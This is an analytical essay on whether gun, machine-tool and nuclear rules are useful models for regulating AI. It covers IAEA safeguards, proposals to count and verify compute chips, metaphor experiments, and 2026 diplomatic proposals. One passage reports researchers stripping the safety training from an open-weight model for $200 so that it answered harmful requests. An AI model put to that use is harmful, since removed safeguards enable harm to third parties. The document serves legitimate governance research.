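# Guns, machine tools and nuclear weapons as analogies for regulating AI

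## Dual-use technology and what an analogy can prove

Dual-use technology can be used both for peaceful purposes and to do serious harm. Enriched uranium is used in power stations and in bombs. A computer-controlled milling machine cuts gears for tractors and, with a different program, parts for missiles. Artificial intelligence (AI) is also dual-use. Makrehchi (2025) points out in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that the models that assist in drug design may also help someone make a new pathogen.

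Governments have regulated older dual-use technologies for decades, so people who argue about AI regulation tend to compare AI to one of them, such as guns, machine tools or nuclear weapons. Each comparison comes with an existing set of rules, and the three sets have very little in common.

AI is also a general-purpose technology, meaning one used across most of the economy, like electricity or computing. A technology can be dual-use without being general-purpose, as plutonium is. Few businesses need plutonium, so tight rules on it inconvenience very few people, while similar rules on computing would inconvenience nearly everyone.

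Developers train an AI model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. The finished numbers, called the model weights, can be copied like any file. Training and running a model both take compute, which means processing power and the chips that supply it. Users can reach a hosted model only through the servers of its developer or a cloud company, so the company can refuse a request or close an account. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall them. Either kind may be a frontier model, which is at or near the highest general capability of its time.

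### Where the three sets of rules take hold

Every regulation needs a control point, which is what the rule applies to. It can be the material, the maker, the sale, the holder, the device or the use.

Gun law mostly regulates who may have a gun and how guns are sold, so the same pistol can be legal for one person to have and illegal for another. Many countries require a licence before someone can own a gun. United States federal law instead bars certain people, including those with felony convictions, from having guns, and requires licensed dealers to run a background check on the buyer. Gun makers also face rules, and criminal law covers what people do with guns.

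A machine tool is a powered machine, such as a lathe or a milling machine, that cuts or shapes metal. Within a country, hardly anyone needs permission to own one. Domestic rules apply to how it is used. Workplace law covers how operators run the machine, and weapons law covers anyone who makes an illegal gun on it. Governments also control exports. They put the more accurate machines on export lists using a performance threshold, a measured figure above which a rule applies. End-use controls, which depend on who will use an item and for what, can stop a shipment that the list alone would allow.

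Nuclear rules start with the material. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, both very hard to make. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of nuclear material and checks them through on-site inspections. States own the weapons, and companies need a licence to run reactors. Nobody can own a bomb privately, even with a clean record.

### From a comparison to a rule

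People who argue for a policy by analogy start with a known case where a rule works tolerably well, point to a feature it shares with the new case, and conclude that the rule should carry over because of that feature. Most of the trouble is in showing that the shared feature justifies applying the rule to the new case.

Inspectors help to keep nuclear weapons from spreading because the material needed to make them is scarce, hard to produce and possible to detect. The argument that inspectors should also keep dangerous AI from spreading, because it too could kill a great many people, relies only on the shared danger. Danger explains why governments wanted inspection, but not why it works. If ordinary beach sand exploded like plutonium when packed the right way, the weapon would be at least as dangerous, but inspectors would be useless because nobody can keep accounts of sand. Anyone who wants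 to apply inspection to AI has to find something in AI that is also scarce, hard to produce and possible to detect.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a line of work, led by Girish Sastry and colleagues, that treats advanced chips roughly as nuclear rules treat uranium. Unlike data or algorithms, chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. This makes the analogy much stronger, because it rests on a feature that helps nuclear controls work. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that it still has weaknesses. Chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect. And once someone releases the trained weights, controlling the hardware may no longer achieve much, a problem with no direct nuclear parallel. Makrehchi similarly contrasts fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, with models that spread cheaply once the weights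 are out. The chip comparison may therefore support some controls on training new frontier models, but it gives far less reason to expect control over a model that is already on the internet.

The same check applies to comparisons that don't involve bombs. In computer security, publishing a software flaw has traditionally helped defenders more than attackers, and people have cited this in the debate over whether to publish AI systems that could be misused. Matthijs Maas explains in *AI is Like…*, a survey of AI metaphors from the Institute for Law & AI, that this experience may not carry over, because publication helps in computer security when someone can patch the flaw. Some AI systems exploit social weaknesses, such as people's readiness to believe a convincing fake, and patching those may be very expensive or impossible.

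A failed analogy does not show that the rule it was meant to support is bad. Inspecting AI developers might be a good idea for other reasons, but its supporters would have to give those reasons instead of relying on the IAEA's record.

### Two surveys of the comparisons

To find out how researchers use the nuclear case, Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language work, screened titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. Each work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear case for insight. Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing agreements to AI-enabled weapons. Forty-three works remained.

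Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology fall into four problem areas. The first is the early years of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed plans for international control after the war. The second is security strategy between rival powers. The third is international institutions and agreements, where an "IAEA for AI" is both the most popular model and the most criticised. The newest comparisons concern domestic safety regulation and draw on nuclear power's rules for licensing, incident reporting and liability. People who say "AI is like nuclear weapons" may therefore mean quite different things, and some have the regulation of nuclear power stations in mind.

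Hatz mainly argues that comparing AI to nuclear technology has three uses that do not depend on close similarity, so the usual objection, that the two are too different, does not apply to much of what the comparison is for. The nuclear case supplies concepts, such as deterrence and stability, for describing rivalry between states. It provides lessons about what will not work. It also widens the range of policies that people are willing to discuss, because serious officials in the 1940s proposed handing the most dangerous nuclear activities to an international body.

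This is persuasive, with two reservations. First, the sample includes only works whose authors already thought the nuclear case worth learning from, so their finding uses for it is not strong evidence of its value. Second, the cautionary function covers two different kinds of argument. The argument that inspection will fail for AI because software is intangible needs only a difference between the two cases. But in one of the 43 works, Toby Ord concludes that AI safety research cannot be postponed on the assumption that secrecy will hold, because Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. His argument works only if AI secrets would leak for similar reasons, so it has to be tested like any other analogy. Hatz also reports a warning from the historians in the sample that there was only one early nuclear age, and nobody can rerun it with a different policy.

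Maas collects as many comparisons as possible, whereas Hatz follows one in depth. Maas's survey for the Institute for Law & AI lists 55 analogies under five themes: what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is used for, and what side effects it has. The analogies include a brain, an alien, a stochastic parrot, a slave, an "intelligence forklift" and the new electricity. Guns and machine tools have no entries of their own. The nearest are "weapon", which directs attention to proliferation, traceability and terrorist attacks, and "tool", which directs it to reliability and engineering. Nuclear weapons appear under "critical strategic asset", where the topics are geopolitics and races between states.

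Maas argues that the choice of analogy affects a technology from its first research funding to the court cases about it. The US military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of war like land, sea and air, and this supported the creation of a separate Cyber Command. American law shields websites from liability for what their users post. A chatbot might get some of that protection if it is seen as similar to a search engine, but would not if it counts as the author of its answers. International lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in combat, and each comparison leads to a different view of whether the weapons are legal.

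A law's wording can also become outdated. Maas gives the example of the Outer Space Treaty, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union later developed a system that could carry a warhead through space without technically putting it in orbit. The drafters had used orbit as a proxy for what they cared about, and that proxy no longer fit the technology.

Maas holds that an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That seems fair when the analogy is used to describe something, but it is too generous when someone uses it to predict that a rule will work, because the prediction can fail. Ellen Goodman takes a more practical approach in an essay in the journal *Critical AI*, considering nuclear weapons alongside consumer products, pharmaceuticals and pollution as models for AI law. Goodman expects lawmakers to borrow from many precedents without committing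 to any one.

### Do metaphors change policy opinions?

If a single word can tilt people towards a policy, whoever first compares AI to guns or nuclear weapons has a large advantage, whether or not their argument is sound. The best-known evidence comes from a study of crime metaphors. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students in California a paragraph about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. The crime statistics were identical. The students wrote down what Addison should do, and two coders who did not know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, harsher sentences) and social reform (better schools, less poverty). Of the students who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, compared with 56%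 of those who read about a virus. Only 15 students said the metaphor had influenced them.

In one online follow-up with 253 people, changing only the word "beast" or "virus" in the opening sentence still produced a gap, 71% against 54%. The gap vanished when people instead supplied a synonym for the word and then read a text without the metaphor. The metaphor also affected which information people wanted to look up when it appeared in the first sentence, but not when it appeared in the last. These results suggest that the metaphor works by influencing how people interpret what they read after it.

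In 2013 the same pair published *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, in which participants chose from a fixed list of crime measures, and again they reported an effect. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments based on that design, one in Dutch and three in English, and found no effect of the metaphor in any of them. They added a neutral text that simply called crime a "problem", and versions without the other figurative phrases that might reinforce the metaphor. In two experiments they also measured participants' opinions before they read the text.

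The first three experiments had about 250 participants each and could easily have missed a small effect, but the fourth had 1,026. Scores in the fourth ran from 0 (a person's top two measures were both reform) to 2 (both were enforcement). The average was 1.05 when crime was described as a beast, 1.09 as a virus and 1.10 simply as a problem. In the two experiments that also measured preferences beforehand, reading about crime shifted people towards enforcement whatever the wording.

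Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the meaning of one answer, neighbourhood watch programmes, had changed. People rated it as slightly closer to enforcement in 2011 but as closer to reform by 2014. With that answer recoded, the largest experiment by Steen and colleagues shows a small effect in the predicted direction. With the old coding, the two teams' pooled data show an effect in the opposite direction. The finding is weak evidence because its direction depends on how one answer is classified.

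The reply also contains a cleaner test, in which 521 people chose between only two options, police patrols and school reform. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of those who read the beast metaphor and 53.4% of those who read the virus metaphor. The metaphor therefore probably has some effect, but a much smaller one than it first seemed. The 2011 article had described the effect as larger than the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but in this later test the party gap was almost 22 percentage points and the metaphor's effect was under eight.

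Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, repeated the open-ended question with 115 students and graduates. About a quarter of the answers mixed enforcement and reform equally. Without those answers, readers of the beast metaphor leaned more towards enforcement, but the difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in the predicted direction alone. With the mixed answers included, as in the original procedure, the difference was not significant. Christmann and Göhring call this a successful replication, which overstates the result. Outside crime policy, *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages* compared war, virus and neutral wording and reported no significant effect on policy support.

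Experiments on AI itself are fewer, and they test something slightly different. In a nationally representative online survey, reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues found that people who read a "social progress" text were more supportive of AI than people who read a "Pandora's box" text. Pandora's box is a metaphor, but it is also a warning, and the other text was praise, so the result may show only that praise and warnings affect support for AI.

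Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, separated wording from content more carefully. Four groups of Americans read seven to eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, with the same substance written either with or without human-like language such as "think" and "make decisions". A fifth group read unedited articles about catastrophic AI risks. After a reading test excluded careless participants, 815 responses remained, 97 of them from the fifth group.

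With both technologies pooled, the data favoured "no difference" between the two wordings on twelve of thirteen measures and were inconclusive on the last. Readers of the catastrophe articles did come away with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, but their views on whether users or developers bear responsibility for harm did not shift. One of the articles compares AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Nobody read the same articles without that sentence, so the experiment cannot show whether the comparison contributed to the change in readers' views.

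Neither AI experiment tested whether people want different rules for AI when told it is like a gun rather than a machine tool. The evidence from crime suggests that the word alone would have a small effect at best. Comparisons probably matter more where people reason with them at length, as judges and legislative drafters do. In those settings, it matters whether the argument is sound, and that can be checked.

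### Five questions to put to any comparison

When rules for guns, machine tools and nuclear material work, they do so because of particular features of those items. Five questions identify the features that matter most.

1. Is there a scarce, detectable input? Nuclear inspection depends on one. For AI the candidate is compute, since data and algorithms are neither scarce in the right way nor easy to find.

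2. Can anyone recall a copy? Police can seize a gun, and a company can switch off a hosted model. The weights of an open-weight model stay on every disk where someone has saved them, so any rule that relies on correcting mistakes later is in trouble.

3. How much harm can one user do? The answer sets how many failures a rule can afford. A licensing system that wrongly approves one applicant in ten thousand might be acceptable for hunting rifles. For nuclear bombs it would be a catastrophe. AI models differ in this respect from one another, and the same model may differ from one task to the next.

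4. Does wide possession help defence as much as attack? If it does, a restriction also disarms the people who would have protected themselves and others. Software flaws are the hopeful case, because defenders can find and patch them with the same tools that attackers use. Where the defence is slow or expensive and the attack is cheap, wide possession looks much worse.

5. Can anyone tell harmful use from harmless use, and where? A lathe turns a gun barrel and a length of pipe in much the same way, so the difference may show only in the finished part, in the identity of the customer, or in court afterwards. The company behind a hosted model can at least see the request, although a request for help with a software flaw may look the same whether it comes from the flaw's owner or from a burglar. With an open-weight model on a private computer, there may be nobody in a position to look.

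## Nuclear weapons: controlling a scarce material

Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, expected in the early 1960s. His list of countries that might acquire them by 1973, which appears in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, included eight new ones, among them Sweden, Australia and Japan, and he expected many others to follow as the bomb got cheaper. Only four of the eight built one (China, India, Israel and South Africa), and South Africa later dismantled its weapons. Alliances, luck and a system for tracking two metals all helped limit the spread. Many people have that system in mind when they ask for nuclear-style control of AI.

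### Why the material is the bottleneck

A bomb needs fissile material, in practice uranium-235 or plutonium. Its atoms split when neutrons hit them and release more neutrons, which lets the chain reaction grow rapidly. Uranium-235 makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021). Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosion. The two are chemically the same, so a plant has to separate them using their weight difference of about 1%. Modern enrichment plants do this with thousands of linked centrifuges, each of which raises the share of uranium-235 slightly. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, while weapon designers want about 90%.

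Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Someone then has to dissolve the lethally radioactive spent fuel and extract the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing.

Both routes require a large industrial plant that takes years to build. Anyone can read much of the physics of a bomb in a library, but nobody has found a way to make the fissile material without such a plant. A government that controls enrichment and reprocessing can therefore control who gets a bomb without keeping the physics secret.

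### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had the bomb, and its officials knew that other countries would eventually build one. Dean Acheson of the State Department asked a small board, led by David Lilienthal and advised by Robert Oppenheimer, how the world might control atomic energy. The board did not think inspection alone would be enough. If governments ran their own enrichment plants, every plant would already be close to being a bomb factory, and inspectors would have to guess at intentions. The board wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and the dangerous plants. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

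Bernard Baruch, a financier, took a version of this plan to the United Nations in June. He added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto, and proposed that the United States keep its bombs until the new authority was working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order for the Soviet Union, which wanted to ban and destroy the weapons first and discuss control afterwards. In December ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, and it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

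The order of the steps did as much damage as their content. The United States asked the Soviet Union, which was already building a bomb, to open its territory and stop its programme while the United States kept its own stock. Later negotiators asked for much less. They left the plants in national hands and sent inspectors, which is roughly the arrangement Lilienthal's board had thought inadequate. They then widened the inspectors' powers over several decades. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) shows that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones.

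The episode also counts against the popular idea that governments will agree on AI once something terrible has happened. The Baruch Plan failed sixteen months after Hiroshima, when the shock was fresh, and the main treaty came more than two decades later. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) describes nuclear governance as a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the Käte Hamburger Kolleg's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* treats the story of shocked leaders rushing to stop the bomb's spread as too simple.

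### The bargain

The IAEA, founded in 1957, grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. Its job was to promote nuclear energy and to check that nobody turned it to military use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, after the two superpowers found that they had a common interest in limiting the number of countries with nuclear weapons.

Under the treaty, the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons, but promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire any, and let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to civil nuclear technology and can expect help with it. By Baker's count, only ten states have made no binding commitment to go without nuclear weapons: the five weapon states and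 five outside the treaties.

Countries that let inspectors in get something in return. Klyman and Piliero note that the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, in which the partner receives reactor fuel and agrees not to enrich uranium itself.

The inspections also apply mainly to countries without nuclear weapons. Many of these countries worried that inspection would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage, so the weapon states offered to let the IAEA inspect some of their own commercial plants, but not their weapons programmes.

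### How inspectors balance the books

A country declares how much nuclear material it has and where. To judge how large a discrepancy should worry it, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", which it defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235. For uranium below 20%, which a bomb maker would still have to enrich further, it is 75 kg of uranium-235.

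| Material | Significant quantity | Total weight of metal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 8 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 90% | 25 kg of uranium-235 | about 28 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20% | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 125 kg |
| Reactor fuel enriched to 4% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1,875 kg |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes |

For accounting purposes, inspectors divide a plant into zones, each with measured flows in and out and a stock that someone can measure. For each zone they work out:

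material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 60 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 290 kg. Its books should show 70 kg. Inspectors measure 67 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for. That is less than half a significant quantity, and it may not be missing, since some plutonium sticks to the pipes and scales are imprecise. If the combined measurement error is around 1% of the 300 kg received, a 3 kg gap would be expected even if nobody had diverted any plutonium.

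A much larger plant that handles 8,000 kg a year with the same 1% error would have an expected error of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors could not tell from the accounts alone whether somebody had removed enough plutonium for several bombs, so they also seal containers, install cameras, give items unique identifiers and compare the building with its declared design. They report how much material they cannot account for and how accurate that figure is, but do not have to prove that anyone is making a weapon.

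The thresholds are disputed. A significant quantity differs from a critical mass because it allows for losses in manufacturing. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) discusses the common shorthand of one Nagasaki-type bomb. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, has argued that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. That would lower the plutonium figure to about 1 kg, and the 3 kg gap at the smaller plant would no longer be reassuring.

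### What the inspectors missed

The record at declared sites is excellent. Baker found that, in about 50 years, no state tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under a standard IAEA agreement. No state has acquired nuclear weapons while party to the treaty, although North Korea announced its withdrawal and then built some.

Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while they were under standard agreements, and the IAEA's routine checks did not reveal them. The most embarrassing case was Iraq, where part of the weapons programme ran in buildings next to the ones that inspectors were visiting. It came to light only because Iraq lost a war in 1991. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, call the agency "extraordinarily successful" with the exception of Iraq, which seems generous given the other countries on Baker's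 list.

This gap was built into the standard agreements, whose negotiators assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report hidden plants, that most countries could not manage the full process alone, and that no government would let inspectors roam. After Iraq, states agreed on an Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it must declare much more, including its centrifuge factories and the other buildings on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit those places at 24 hours' notice and, with some limits, take samples almost anywhere else. They still rely heavily on national intelligence services for tips on where to look. In Iran, they found particles of processed uranium at three undeclared sites.

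Each country has to accept the protocol separately, and assessing whether a country has undeclared material is slow. For 2021, the IAEA had still not finished this assessment for 60 of the 132 states with the protocol in force.

Finding a violation does not stop it either. Inspectors discovered in the early 1990s that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. Years of diplomacy followed, but North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

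### Chips as uranium

The best-known plan to copy these controls is an "IAEA for AI". Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have argued for an agency on that scale, UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed one, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has pointed to the IAEA as a guide. Inspectors would need something to count, usually proposed to be the specialised chips used to train AI models.

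*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the fullest case for controlling AI chips as governments control nuclear material. Sellers can withhold chips, and inspectors can count them and measure their speed. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them in a building that draws a great deal of power, which is hard to hide. Chips are also easier to control than nuclear equipment in one respect, because their supply chain is more concentrated. The goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list, through which governments coordinate nuclear exports, have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while some steps in making an advanced chip depend on a single company.

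The rules could also leave ordinary computing alone. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

In this model, chips are the counted material, data centres are the declared sites, and an international agency sends the inspectors. Each chip would have an entry in a registry, much as nuclear items carry serial numbers, and inspectors would check that the chips are at their registered locations. Sastry and colleagues present the registry as one of several possible measures, and disagree among themselves about which would be desirable. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, go much further. They want a "pause button" that would let governments halt any training run above a set amount of compute, and they cite the nuclear treaty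 as a precedent.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, and a data centre more like an enrichment plant, because the thing being processed is data. The difference matters more than they suggest. Inspectors who count plutonium can tell how much is missing and might be in a bomb. Counting chips would not tell them how the chips had been used, since a correctly registered chip could have spent the past three months training a forbidden model and would still be available to train another.

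There is no fixed significant quantity of chips either, because a developer with fewer chips can complete the same training run by taking longer. A state with too little plutonium for a bomb can't make up the shortfall by waiting. A US executive order of 2023, no longer in force, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for a training run. Sastry and colleagues assume that Nvidia's H100 chip performs up to 990 trillion operations a second and manages 30% of that in practice. At that rate, a run at the threshold needs about 94 million chip-hours, which a developer could get from 39,000 chips in 100 days or from fewer than 11,000 chips in a year.

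Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with centrifuges. They deal with it by estimating the "breakout time", the least time a country would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. An AI agency could estimate something similar for each country or company, but it would also have to check what the chips were doing.

### Baker's case that checking is manageable

Baker starts with the narrow task of checking compliance with rules on training runs that use very large numbers of specialised chips. The chips would carry a mechanism to make this possible, such as a log of their activity that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Inspectors would visit to confirm that the chips and the mechanisms were present and intact. Baker then asks, for each of the main political obstacles, whether some nuclear agreement overcame one at least as bad.

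Governments may not want to disclose where their data centres are, but nearly all of them disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Companies will worry that inspectors could steal their secrets, but inspectors under the New START treaty counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their shape, and the IAEA reported no substantiated leak of confidential inspection data. The cost also looks bearable, since by Baker's rough calculation, inspecting the relevant data centres would cost about the same as nuclear inspection or less.

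The conclusion holds only if engineers first develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data. Governments would also have to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could expand quickly once there was political will. Baker concedes that states are probably less willing to accept costly checks for AI than they were for nuclear weapons.

This is a good argument against the view that checking is hopeless, but it has a weakness. For each obstacle, Baker cites a nuclear agreement that overcame it, but not always the same agreement. Countries let IAEA inspectors into their power stations, while the superpowers let each other's inspectors near their missiles. An AI agreement would have to deal with commercial secrets and military rivalry in the same building at the same time. The superpower treaties are still the better precedent, because the countries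 with the most AI chips are the United States and China. Both are nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so neither has had to open its whole nuclear programme to the IAEA.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection of data centres as "currently deployable", but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Tests strong enough to catch a determined cheat, including taking sample chips apart, are not yet feasible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers ways to check what the chips have been doing: tapping a data centre's network, using sensors to help estimate how much computing a site has done, and rerunning part of a declared job to see whether the results match.

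### Hidden chips

Even tiny traces of plutonium and enriched uranium can reveal a secret plant. Afina and Lewis's main technical objection to an IAEA for AI is that software leaves no comparable traces. Sastry and colleagues partly agree, since chips don't emit radiation and inspectors therefore can't use the methods that determine a nuclear sample's exact composition from its radiation. If someone empties a secret data centre before inspectors arrive, they won't be able to tell from swabs what was there.

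Data centres do leave other signs, above all their electricity use. With servers and cooling, an H100 draws very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the 39,000 chips in the example would need around 55 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes. Intelligence agencies can look for power use on that scale, follow purchases and listen to whistleblowers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes whistleblower programmes for this purpose.

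Technical research has so far made more progress on declared sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world for evidence of how the centre's chips are used, and explicitly leaves undeclared chips out of scope. That is reasonable for one paper, but an agency that ignored undeclared chips would repeat the mistake the IAEA made in Iraq. Smugglers have already taken large numbers of advanced chips into China.

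### Falling compute requirements

Physics sets the minimum amount of plutonium a bomb needs. Engineers can find ways to use somewhat less, as the dispute over significant quantities shows, but they can't go below that minimum. No such minimum is known for the compute AI needs, and developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less.

Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Their data end in 2023. AI systems have since begun to do some of the research that reduces compute needs, so the halving time may now be shorter.

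At the 2024 rate, the requirement falls by a factor of about 2.8 in a year and about 23 in three years. After three years, the run that took 39,000 chips for 100 days would take around 1,700 of the same chips, drawing about as much power as a large hospital. Newer chips would reduce the number further. An inspector might well miss a site that small, though the original would be hard to overlook.

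Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly lower the threshold, based on tests of what models can do with a given amount of compute. This keeps the written rule up to date, but each reduction brings in more sites and more people with ordinary reasons for owning chips. Sastry and colleagues expect progress in hardware and software to weaken controls on compute, so the controls may delay the spread of a capability but not prevent it. The delay helps only if someone uses it to build defences.

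### Copies, companies and general use

The comparison is weakest for model weights. People who knew how to design a bomb have often been unable to build one because they lacked the material, whereas someone with a copy of a model's weights can skip the expensive step of training it. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used $200 and a single chip to strip the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. The model then answered most of the harmful requests they gave it.

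A nuclear inspector who arrives late may still find the plutonium, but an AI inspector has to act before the training run ends, or at least before the weights get out. Chip controls still have some effect after that, because running a model for millions of users takes a lot of compute, but they do very little to stop one person from running a single copy.

Klyman and Piliero also point out that private companies lead in AI. In 2023 companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. But companies also run many nuclear power stations, which the IAEA inspects under agreements with their governments, so private leadership is a smaller obstacle to similar oversight of AI than it sounds. A larger difference is that an AI developer may have good commercial reasons to publish its weights, while a power company rarely wants to give its uranium away.

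They also argue that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use, whereas the same AI model can help design a medicine or a nerve agent. The nuclear line is blurrier than they suggest, because the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, which is much of what the long dispute over Iran has been about. But inspectors can at least measure how far uranium has been enriched, while nobody can tell from a model's training compute which of its uses are peaceful.

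Horowitz and Kahn reject the nuclear analogy most thoroughly, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium, and that its strategic value rises gradually. A country either has a nuclear bomb or does not, and even an old bomb changes how other countries treat its owner, whereas an AI model slightly worse than the best is usually only slightly less useful. Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies that set standards for technologies already in wide use, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Afina and Lewis prefer something like the US drug regulator, with an international scientific panel like the one for climate change.

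The objection from general use is strong against any scheme to license AI as such, but much weaker against the compute proposals, which would apply only to a tiny share of chips. Horowitz and Kahn argue against withholding inputs, citing smuggling and predicting that Chinese firms will eventually catch up. Sastry and colleagues also expect the controls to leak and weaken, so the two sides disagree over whether a few years' delay is enough to justify the controls. Nuclear controls leak too, as when smugglers helped North Korea, but few people conclude that they were a waste.

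The most interesting objection is that AI's value increases gradually. If a slightly better model brings only a slight advantage, countries have less reason to accept inspectors, but missing 5% of the chips also matters much less than missing a bomb. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence could bring a sudden and lasting advantage, though they regard the idea as unproven. If it does bring one, inspection will be more necessary and its mistakes more serious.

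The Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* gives the critics a more modest reply. It argues from nuclear history against an unrestrained race, which would spread unsafe systems faster. That may well be right, but it supports restraint in general and doesn't depend on counting chips.

### International proposals in late 2026

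Governments are talking about international control of AI more seriously than when most of these critics wrote. On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve science and medicine and be kept from bad actors.

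Independent checking is the closest of these to nuclear inspection, but the experts would examine how a developer manages risk, and the announcement contains no plan to count chips. The UK's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) advises that Britain needs the support of the United States and China.

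The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. At a summit in Washington that month, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The channel has little in common with the IAEA, but it resembles Klyman and Piliero's suggestion to adapt the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea so that countries would warn each other about dangerous AI incidents or large training runs.

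Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such a promise would be extremely hard to check. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre but cannot see whether an officer thought about a decision before approving it. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* warns that AI arms control will fail without a way to check compliance, as nuclear disarmament would.

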